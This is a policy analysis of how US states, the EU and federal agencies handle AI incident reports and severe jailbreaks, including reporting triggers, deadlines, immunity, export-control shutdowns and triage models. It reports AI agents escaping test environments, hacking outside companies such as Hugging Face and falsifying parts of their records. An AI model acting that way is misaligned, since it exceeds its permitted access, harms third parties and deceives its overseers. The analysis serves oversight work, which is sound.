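An alarming test result from an unreleased model is not a critical safety incident, because showing what a model could do has not harmed anyone. In California the result might appear in the next summary of internal risks, up to three months later on the standard schedule. Whether it must appear depends on what the test found. The ability to break out of the company's network is plainly a risk of internal use, but the ability to help a stranger make a pathogen is mostly a risk of release, so the developer might leave that result out of the summary. New York's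 rule is similar, but the state's office must agree to any schedule other than quarterly.

The EU's Code requires a risk report before a company puts a model on the market, so the AI Office might learn what the company found only shortly before launch, or never if the company doesn't launch the model. OpenAI announced its concerns about Astra's hacking ability while the model was still in development, but no incident-reporting duty in these laws clearly required the announcement.

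#### The agent in someone else's system

At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said that the break-in at Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" in the state's law, Mission Local reports. Nobody was killed or injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the law's description of a deceptive model could apply.

Arnold and Llerena examined its conditions in July. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The exception for tests probably did not apply, because the test was designed to measure hacking ability, not to elicit an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to meet was a materially increased catastrophic risk, because the actual harm was limited.

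Snow's answer did not take account of METR's finding, published later, that agents had falsified parts of their records. That finding strengthens the case for deception, but more evidence of deception would not by itself show that catastrophic risk had increased. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. In August, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

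New York's office could read the same definition differently. It can also write rules that add reporting requirements, including for information after an incident, and this power could matter more. It is less clear whether the office could use it to broaden what triggers a report.

It is unclear whether EU law requires companies to report an attack that began during a test. An attack on an outside company looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, which companies should report within five days under the Code. However, the AI Act generally excludes research and testing done before a model goes on the market. That exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but lawyers could argue over whether an accidental escape from a laboratory test counts as such testing. In the Hugging Face case, some agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, so the exclusion is a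 weaker defence than if every agent had used an unreleased model.

None of these reporting duties requires the developer to tell the company whose system its agent entered. A new law meant to protect that company should require this, because a state office that reads a report two weeks later can't fix the flaw in the company's system. Without such a requirement, the victim can wait months to find out, as Australia did after the Medicare breach.

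### What happens when the trigger is too broad

One response is to require companies to report everything worrying. The US CyberTipline, which receives reports of child sexual abuse online, shows the risk of this approach. Federal law requires online platforms to report apparent abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which runs the tipline and passes reports to the police. Platforms don't have to search for the material, but they face fines if they knowingly fail to report what they find, so they have good reason to send a report when in doubt.

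In 2023 the tipline received 36.2 million reports, or about 99,000 a day. The centre escalated 63,892 of them, about one in 570, as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger. The rest included reports of many serious crimes, but also of repeated copies of images that people had shared in outrage or as a bad joke.

Besides being numerous, reports can be hard to prioritize. *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2024) found that police struggled to tell which tips would lead them to someone abusing a child. Two reports could each describe one uploaded file and look equally minor, even if only one concerned an active abuser. The law requires platforms to report but lets them decide most of what a report contains, and some did not say whether an employee had viewed the file. Without that information, investigators might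 need a warrant to open it.

In 2024 the total fell to 20.5 million, partly because the centre let platforms combine reports about the same viral event. The 20.5 million reports covered 29.2 million separate incidents, so most of the decline came from combining reports.

An AI incident office is unlikely to receive anything like this volume. Only a handful of companies train models above the threshold, and incidents such as an agent escaping don't number in the millions. The comparison is a better argument against making developers report every jailbreak, since users produce those constantly. It also supports requiring a few useful facts in each report, such as the model's version and whether the danger is continuing. SB 53 already reduces the office's workload a little, because officials must review reports from developers but may choose whether to review those from the public.

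California has the opposite problem of too few reports. Mission Local quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, as saying it was unclear "if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". An office that receives almost no reports can't tell whether companies are safe, are failing to report, or fall outside the law's definition. Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in fields such as biology and hacking, and security failures, even when nobody has been hurt. They would keep the narrow triggers for more burdensome disclosures. The broader requirement seems right for short notices from a few large companies, particularly if the office can drop categories that prove uninformative.

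### What a deadline changes

The effect of a reporting deadline depends heavily on when it starts to run. California's 15 days run from "discovering" a critical safety incident, so a company that is slow to decide what happened can delay the report. New York's 72 hours can also start when the company learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, which makes it harder to postpone the deadline by leaving the investigation unfinished.

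OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July. If each rule had applied from that day, a report would have been due on 23 July under New York's rule, 25 July under the Code and 4 August under California's rule. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, so none of these deadlines would have brought the news out sooner.

A short deadline also means the first report will have little detail. SB 53 requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement", and whether the incident involved internal use. A company could supply all of this without saying how the agents escaped, how long they went unnoticed or when it warned the victim. These are among the questions Arnold and Llerena most want answered. California and New York let a developer amend its report later but don't require it to.

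The EU's Code handles this better by letting the company report quickly and add detail later. An engineer can write the first report in an hour and return to containing the agent. The company sends that report by the deadline, updates it at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and files a final report within 60 days of resolving it. It must keep the records for at least five years, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

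How officials handle a report matters as much as when they receive it. California's emergency office may have little ability to judge a model's hacking abilities, though the state can share reports with federal agencies. From 1 January 2027, the state must also publish an annual summary with companies' names removed. If only one incident qualifies, readers may still guess the company. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) treats how to sort incident information as one of the main choices California still has to make, and argues that the state must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

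### Separating reports from punishment

A company is more likely to report a mistake if the report won't become the main evidence against it. Aviation has tried such protection for half a century. In December 1974, the crew of a TWA airliner misunderstood an instruction about when to descend and flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

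The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over in 1976. Under the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a pilot, controller or mechanic describes a near miss to NASA, which removes names before sharing the lessons. If the FAA later finds a violation by other means, it waives the penalty for someone who reported within ten days and had no violation in the previous five years, provided the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.

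State AI laws do almost the reverse. Illinois will send incident reports straight to its attorney general, and New York's office must consider doing so. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but nobody yet knows whether this will hold in practice. Companies have some reason to worry about reporting. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, California's attorney general announced an investigation, while a company that had kept a similar incident quiet would have attracted no attention.

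Immunity could shield negligence, since a developer could skip basic precautions, report each escape promptly and never pay for the damage. Aviation's reporting scheme avoids much of this problem because it does not excuse deliberate violations and leaves accidents to separate investigators. But the scheme mainly protects individuals, who have little to gain from a near miss. An AI company may save millions by running a test without proper isolation, so it needs a stronger deterrent.

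Evidence is also harder to get in AI than in aviation. The FAA can often establish a violation from radar or a controller's recording without using the pilot's report. The evidence about an escaped agent is mostly in the developer's own logs. If the law barred officials from using anything connected with a report, a negligent company could protect itself by reporting first.

A narrower protection would suit AI companies better. Officials could not use a prompt, honest report as proof of a violation, but they could still demand the logs, and victims could still sue. The protection would end if the company had hidden facts or let the same failure happen twice. OpenAI could then have reported the failure of its software store on 5 July without fearing that the report itself would lead to a fine, but it would still have been accountable for starting tens of thousands of new agents on the same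 store.

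## When governments intervene directly

A company can report a dangerous flaw and still decide to leave its model online. Officials can overrule that decision only if they have powers beyond a reporting law. The US Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026, the European Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since August, and California took OpenAI to court in November.

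### The legal basis of the US order

The June order that took Fable 5 offline was an "is informed" letter covering every foreign person. Such a letter tells one company, in confidence and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has sent these letters fairly regularly to US sellers of chips and chip-making equipment, but about specific customers in China or elsewhere.

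Commerce could act quickly because it needed no other department's agreement. Jeffrey Kessler, who is in charge of export controls, told Congress that there had been no interagency review and that the law didn't require one, S&P Global reported. Ordinary licence applications also go to the State, Defense and Energy departments.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the order's legal basis novel and uncertain. Lutnick's letter cited two provisions. The first is a regulation on exports for military intelligence in a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order also applied to Canadians and Germans. The second, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. This provision fits better, but the government still has to show that Anthropic was exporting something.

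When someone abroad uses Fable 5, they send a prompt to Anthropic's servers and receive text, while the model's weights stay on the servers. A company makes a "deemed export" only if it releases technology to a foreigner inside the United States, and the Commerce Department explained in 2016 that potential access is not a release. The department has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

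Commerce could reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on a huge number of its answers. Harvard Law Review answers that programmers can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, though with difficulty, yet the rules expressly exclude finished programs from deemed exports.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was less critical of the government and called its legal framework at least plausible, reasoning that a model's individual answers might count as controlled technology if they contained information needed to build hacking tools. But Rozenshtein wrote this before Bloomberg published the letter, which restricted the models as a whole and mentioned no particular kind of answer. Rozenshtein also notes that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests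 that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, arguing that no statute authorised the order. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, sooner than a court would normally decide such a case. The 2018 Act also exempts export-control decisions from the usual law on court review of agencies, so challengers mostly have to argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

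Export controls are also poorly suited to the danger, because a jailbreak works equally well for criminals inside and outside the United States. The order stopped Americans from using Fable 5 only because Anthropic couldn't check nationality. If it could have, attackers who were US citizens would have kept their access, and Anthropic's foreign engineers would have lost access to the model they needed to repair.

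The order also puts pressure on other developers. Under President Trump's executive order of 2 June, companies may voluntarily give officials a new model up to 30 days before release. Kessler told Congress that companies now know Commerce has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow that path. An administration official told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) warns that the same legal theory could extend export controls to many other ways foreigners use technology remotely.

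### What the European Commission can do

The EU AI Act gives the European Commission several powers over general-purpose models. *Article 91* covers requests for information, *Article 92* evaluations, and *Article 93* measures to reduce risk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, adds procedures and an emergency power.

| Power | Main condition |
|---|---|
| Request documents and information | The request must give its legal basis, purpose and deadline |
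| Evaluate a model | The information is insufficient, or the AI Office is investigating a systemic risk |
| Request measures to reduce a risk | An evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" |
| Request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model | The step is "necessary and appropriate" |
| Order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market | There is an urgent risk of serious damage and, at first sight, a breach of the Act |
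| Fine a company up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The company has had at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings |

The evaluation power could be very useful for triage because it could let officials or independent experts see the worst that a jailbreak unlocks, which otherwise only the developer can find out. The Commission can demand the model's weights, access to the servers that run it, and everything the company's own staff can reach. It can also make the company switch off logging so that it can't watch the tests.

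The emergency power requires an apparent breach of the Act as well as a danger, which leaves a gap. If a company assesses its risks carefully and someone still finds a universal jailbreak, the company may have broken no rule, so the Commission might be unable to order interim measures. The Commission could request a restriction under Article 93 and fine the company for ignoring the request, but that would take longer.

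The Commission has not yet used its stronger powers on OpenAI or Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), published on 6 December, reports that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies over agents that escaped from tests and hacked other organisations. Bloomberg's sources said the investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. In October, the Commission had asked for more detail about the breaches and whether they affected organisations in the EU.

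The sources thought the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment despite the Act's exemption for research, but lawyers have questioned that reading. If the investigations open in December, they will begin about five months after the attack on Hugging Face, so they will show little about how the Commission would handle an emergency.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta filed a *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and of testing models in a flawed environment when it knew they were dangerous. The complaint relies on laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, which long predate frontier AI, rather than on SB 53, the state's AI safety law. Officials had said that the Hugging Face attack did not meet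 SB 53's definition of an incident.

EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 for each proven violation. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during tests. If a court counted each of 80 such events as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The state may count violations differently, such as by the number of people misled. An injunction would matter more, because it could require OpenAI to change how it isolates and monitors its tests.

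A lawsuit protects the accused company better than a confidential letter does, since the accusation is public and a judge has to weigh the evidence. But lawsuits are too slow to contain a flaw. Bonta sued four months after the attack. Lawsuits are mainly useful for deterring carelessness and obtaining records, though Bonta accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little beyond blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI's admission about the 80 incidents is now part of the case against it, which may make other companies more guarded with regulators.

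### A scale of responses

On 12 June, officials acted as if their only options were a voluntary fix or a shutdown. Two weeks later, CNAS published a longer list by Ben Hayum. A government could ask for a patch, broader changes to the safeguards, or identity checks on users. It could also cut off public access or help likely targets defend themselves. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) matches similar remedies to severity, from a patch and monitoring for a narrow jailbreak to an emergency order for an acute threat to national security.

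Neither proposal says in detail how much evidence each step needs. The table suggests one answer.

| Response | Severity that justifies it | Evidence needed | Who could review it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A narrow jailbreak that gives attackers some new help | The company reproduces the jailbreak | An appeal panel, if the finder or company objects |
| Broader safeguard changes | A technique that works on many tasks | It still works on variations that the engineers had not seen | CAISI or another outside tester |
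| Identity checks | A serious capability gain that filters can't reliably block | A comparison with other models, and at least one failed fix | The same tester, at a set date |
| Suspension | Severe harm is likely and no milder step would prevent it in time | A written finding by a tester independent of the company and its rivals | A court, with notice to the legislature |
| Help for likely targets | Any flaw that could lead to a serious attack | A credible report | The coordinator, afterwards |

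Helping likely targets is often the mildest response. A warning to power companies, for example, does not affect the developer's customers, and it can go out before testing is complete as long as it leaves out the technique. Such help is also one of the few responses that still works once a model's weights are public.

Companies need to prepare identity checks in advance. In June, Anthropic found that it couldn't start verifying millions of users in an afternoon. If it had already been able to limit Fable 5's riskier functions to verified customers, officials could have demanded that limit and left everyone else's access alone. Identity checks also exclude legitimate users who can't or won't prove who they are, and attackers can get around them by stealing verified accounts.

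Most proposals focus on suspension because it does the most damage if it is a mistake. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* recommends that the government publish its criteria, produce a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm", and send that finding to congressional committees within 48 hours. A suspension order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. Commerce's export-control bureau could restrict a model only after a written finding by CAISI.

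A better test than ongoing harm would be whether severe harm is likely. A jailbreak that would let thousands of people attack hospitals causes no ongoing harm until somebody uses it, so the proposed standard would force officials to wait for the first attack. The 30-day limit should also be shorter, because it would not have helped in June, when the whole shutdown lasted 19 days.

Rasser's timetable is tighter. A new agency would have 72 hours to check the claim and could then impose a temporary order, which would lapse unless the agency issued a full written decision within 30 days. Developers spend months testing their own models, but Rasser argues that 72 hours is enough because the agency would only be checking one claim against results it already had from pre-release tests. This is convincing for most jailbreaks, because a tester can run the prompt many times in a day. It is much less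 convincing for a claim that a model can help design a pathogen, which may take weeks of trials with specialists to check.

### Acting at once or waiting for tests

Rasser's agency would leave the model online for up to three days while it checked the claim. Whether that is wise depends on how likely the flaw is to be severe, and on how much harm would come from leaving a severely flawed model online or from taking a model offline needlessly.

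Suppose suspending the model causes a loss of *c* a day, a severe flaw left open causes a loss of *h* a day, and the reported flaw has a probability *p* of being severe. If tests take *T* days, suspending the model during the tests causes a loss of *cT*, while leaving it online causes an expected loss of *phT*. Suspension is therefore better when *p* exceeds *c*/*h*.

If *h* is 20 times *c*, the threshold is 5%. At a probability of 2%, the expected loss from waiting is 0.4*c* a day, which is less than the cost of suspension. At 20%, it is 4*c* a day, and officials should act first.

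The length of the tests cancels out of the comparison, so faster tests don't change which choice is better. They do make both mistakes less damaging, as the table shows for *h* = 20*c*.

| Time needed for tests | Cost of suspending a harmless model | Cost of leaving a severe flaw open |
|---|---|---|
| 19 days | 19*c* | 380*c* |
| 3 days | 3*c* | 60*c* |
| 12 hours | 0.5*c* | 10*c* |

Two sides that disagree over whether *p* is 3% or 30% would often do better to spend a week on the tests than on arguing. A government that wants to make fewer serious mistakes should therefore pay for testers on call, access to the model arranged in advance, and stored results from other models for comparison.

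A milder option raises the threshold for suspension. Suppose a strict temporary filter costs a tenth as much as a suspension and prevents 80% of the harm. The filter is better than doing nothing once *p* exceeds about 0.6%. Suspension is better than the filter only once *p* exceeds 22.5%, when preventing the remaining 20% of the harm justifies the extra cost. Officials who consider only suspension or inaction would suspend the model at 5%, where the filter is the better choice.

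#### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats a day of severe harm as equal to 20 ordinary days of lost service, but some harm, such as a pandemic, is irreversible, and no amount of chatbot service can compensate for it. Raising *h* doesn't fully solve this, because if *h* is 10,000 times *c*, the threshold falls to 0.01%, and almost any biology report would justify a shutdown. Officials also need a minimum standard of evidence, for example that an independent tester has reproduced the dangerous answer at least once.

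A suspension can also do harm after it ends, because customers who move to another supplier may stay there. According to Rasser, Legion told the court that losing access was eroding its viability as a business. Rasser also argues that unpredictable shutdowns push foreign customers towards Chinese models. The think tank CEPA argues that the June order hurt the defenders it was supposed to protect. If security teams find fewer vulnerabilities while a model is offline, the suspension leads to some successful attacks, the kind of harm that officials are trying to prevent.

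Suspending a model prevents harm only if attackers have no substitute. If they can get the same help from another model, as Anthropic argued in June, *h* is close to zero even if the output looks frightening.

The formula also ignores how people will respond once they know the rule. If a 5% chance of severity is enough to take a product offline, a rival can force a shutdown just by making a claim that officials think has a 5% chance of being true. Honest finders may keep quiet about a modest flaw to avoid causing a shutdown. Even if everyone is honest, a company that received 100 such reports a year and suspended its model for three days each time would be offline for 300 days.

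### Three ways to share the work

Using the formula also requires deciding who should estimate *p*, *c* and *h*. The company loses revenue during a suspension, while strangers suffer most of the harm from an attack. Officials have nearly the opposite incentive, because the public would blame them more readily for an attack than for a company's lost sales. Each side's estimates are therefore likely to err in the direction that protects it.

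| Arrangement | Best case for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Industry triage, with the government informed | The developer can test and restrict its model fastest | It gains from a low grade |
| Government triage | Officials have no product to sell and may hold classified evidence | They have few experts and face political pressure |
| Joint triage with agreed triggers | Both sides know in advance what each result will lead to | They have to agree on the triggers, and later on the grades |

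#### Industry triage

A developer can test a jailbreak and apply a filter while an agency is still arranging access. For the great majority of jailbreaks, which give attackers little or nothing new, government involvement would only add delay.

The company has a commercial reason to understate the few severe reports. Informing the government does not correct this if officials receive only the company's summary. Anthropic accepts that self-regulation has limits, and said on 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

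#### Government triage

An agency could compare all companies' models by the same standard and use intelligence about what hostile groups can already do. But Rasser put CAISI's staff at roughly 30 in July and its total funding since 2024 at about $30 million, around a tenth of what its British counterpart spends. Staffing a single desk around the clock takes five or six people, up to a fifth of the staff, not counting anyone who tests the reported jailbreaks.

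Money can solve the staffing problem more easily than the political problem. The Commerce Secretary can dismiss CAISI's leaders at will. In March, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk in a dispute over restrictions that the company wanted on the use of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order, and Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. This does not prove that the order was retaliation, but without a published finding, even officials who acted in good faith would struggle to show that they had.

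Rasser would give the new agency's leaders fixed, staggered terms, fund the agency from the federal budget rather than industry fees, and require unclassified findings. These measures would make favouritism harder to hide, but a president could still use export controls again unless Congress also limited that power.

Rivals also have the most to gain from a report when a government triages it, because officials can shut a product down, as they did after Amazon's warning. The R Street Institute, a think tank, asks whether the government now has a kill switch for any vulnerability "regardless of who makes the claim". A rival that reports to the developer instead can normally cause only some wasted work, though the developer may be too quick to dismiss the warning as a tactic.

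#### Joint triage

Under joint triage, the company and the government would agree before any incident what each result requires. For example:

1. The company sends CAISI every jailbreak that it provisionally grades as high or critical, within a day. CAISI sends the company every report that it receives from someone else.
2. Both test it at the same time, on the same version, and compare it with the same set of other models.
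3. If both grade it critical, the company restricts the affected function within two hours and withdraws the model if that fails.
4. If they disagree, the company applies a strict filter for 72 hours while a third tester, such as the UK AI Security Institute, repeats the decisive test.
5. The restriction ends at the deadline unless the government publishes a finding that justifies extending it.

This would have suited the Fable 5 dispute well, because a shared test could have clarified what the two sides disagreed about. It also gives a rival less to gain from exaggerating a report, since a claim alone triggers only tests and the accused company sees the evidence.

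Companies may bargain for thresholds so high that nothing ever reaches them. Graders may also disagree about the score, in which case a threshold would not settle the argument. The Atlantic Council adds that companies may stop sharing results with CAISI if those results can lead to a restriction, and recommends that the thresholds not depend on what companies volunteer. CAISI would therefore need its own tests and a channel for reports from outside finders.

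Joint triage is still the best of the three for severe jailbreaks of models that run on a company's servers, and industry triage is enough for minor ones. A government will have to take the lead when a company refuses to take part or when the decisive evidence is classified. For those cases, it needs a legal power narrower than a ban on all foreign users.

### What Anthropic promised, and what has followed

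Anthropic made four commitments to the US government when Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June:

- It will give government testers early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help.
- It will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, notify officials, and let them test the new safeguards. It will also share its threat reports before publication and take part in the federal vulnerability clearinghouse, now called Gold Eagle.
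- It will set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government tests.
- It will work with the government and other developers on a voluntary security and evaluation standard for the industry.

Lutnick's letter was more general. Besides the promises on protocols and malicious activity, it recorded Anthropic's promise to look for security risks and address them, according to the law firm Spencer Fane. Frenkel and Swanson report that Commerce "reserves the right to reevaluate" its decision if Anthropic fails to keep its promises.

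Under these promises, officials should get evidence sooner than they did in June. But Anthropic did not define "significant" or "quickly", and none of the commitments states when it would have to restrict a model. If Anthropic and the government disagreed again about a jailbreak's severity, the government's main leverage would still be the threat of another export-control order.

Other developers have agreed to something similar, but its content is secret. On 3 August, the White House announced that it had finalised the voluntary testing framework required by the June executive order. It did not release the document, the tests or a start date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). The agreement, which the administration says includes OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies, was still not public in mid-October, according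 to *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026). Outsiders can't tell whether it covers jailbreaks found after release.

CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has published more. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026) advises developers to set severity scores in advance, open a channel for reports from affected outsiders, run drills and notify the government. The advice is voluntary and mainly concerns agents that take significant actions nobody told them to take. A jailbroken model that helps an attacker is doing what the attacker asked, so it generally falls outside that definition. The agencies also list incident severity scores as an area for future work.

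The industry has made a little more progress on rating severity. Ferreira reported that the Frontier Model Forum has proposed a rating system, so a common scale no longer depends on Anthropic alone. Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds have asked the administration to give CAISI more resources and to open testing to universities and independent evaluators. But by early December, neither CAISI nor any group of companies had announced a standing process for jointly deciding how to respond to a severe jailbreak.
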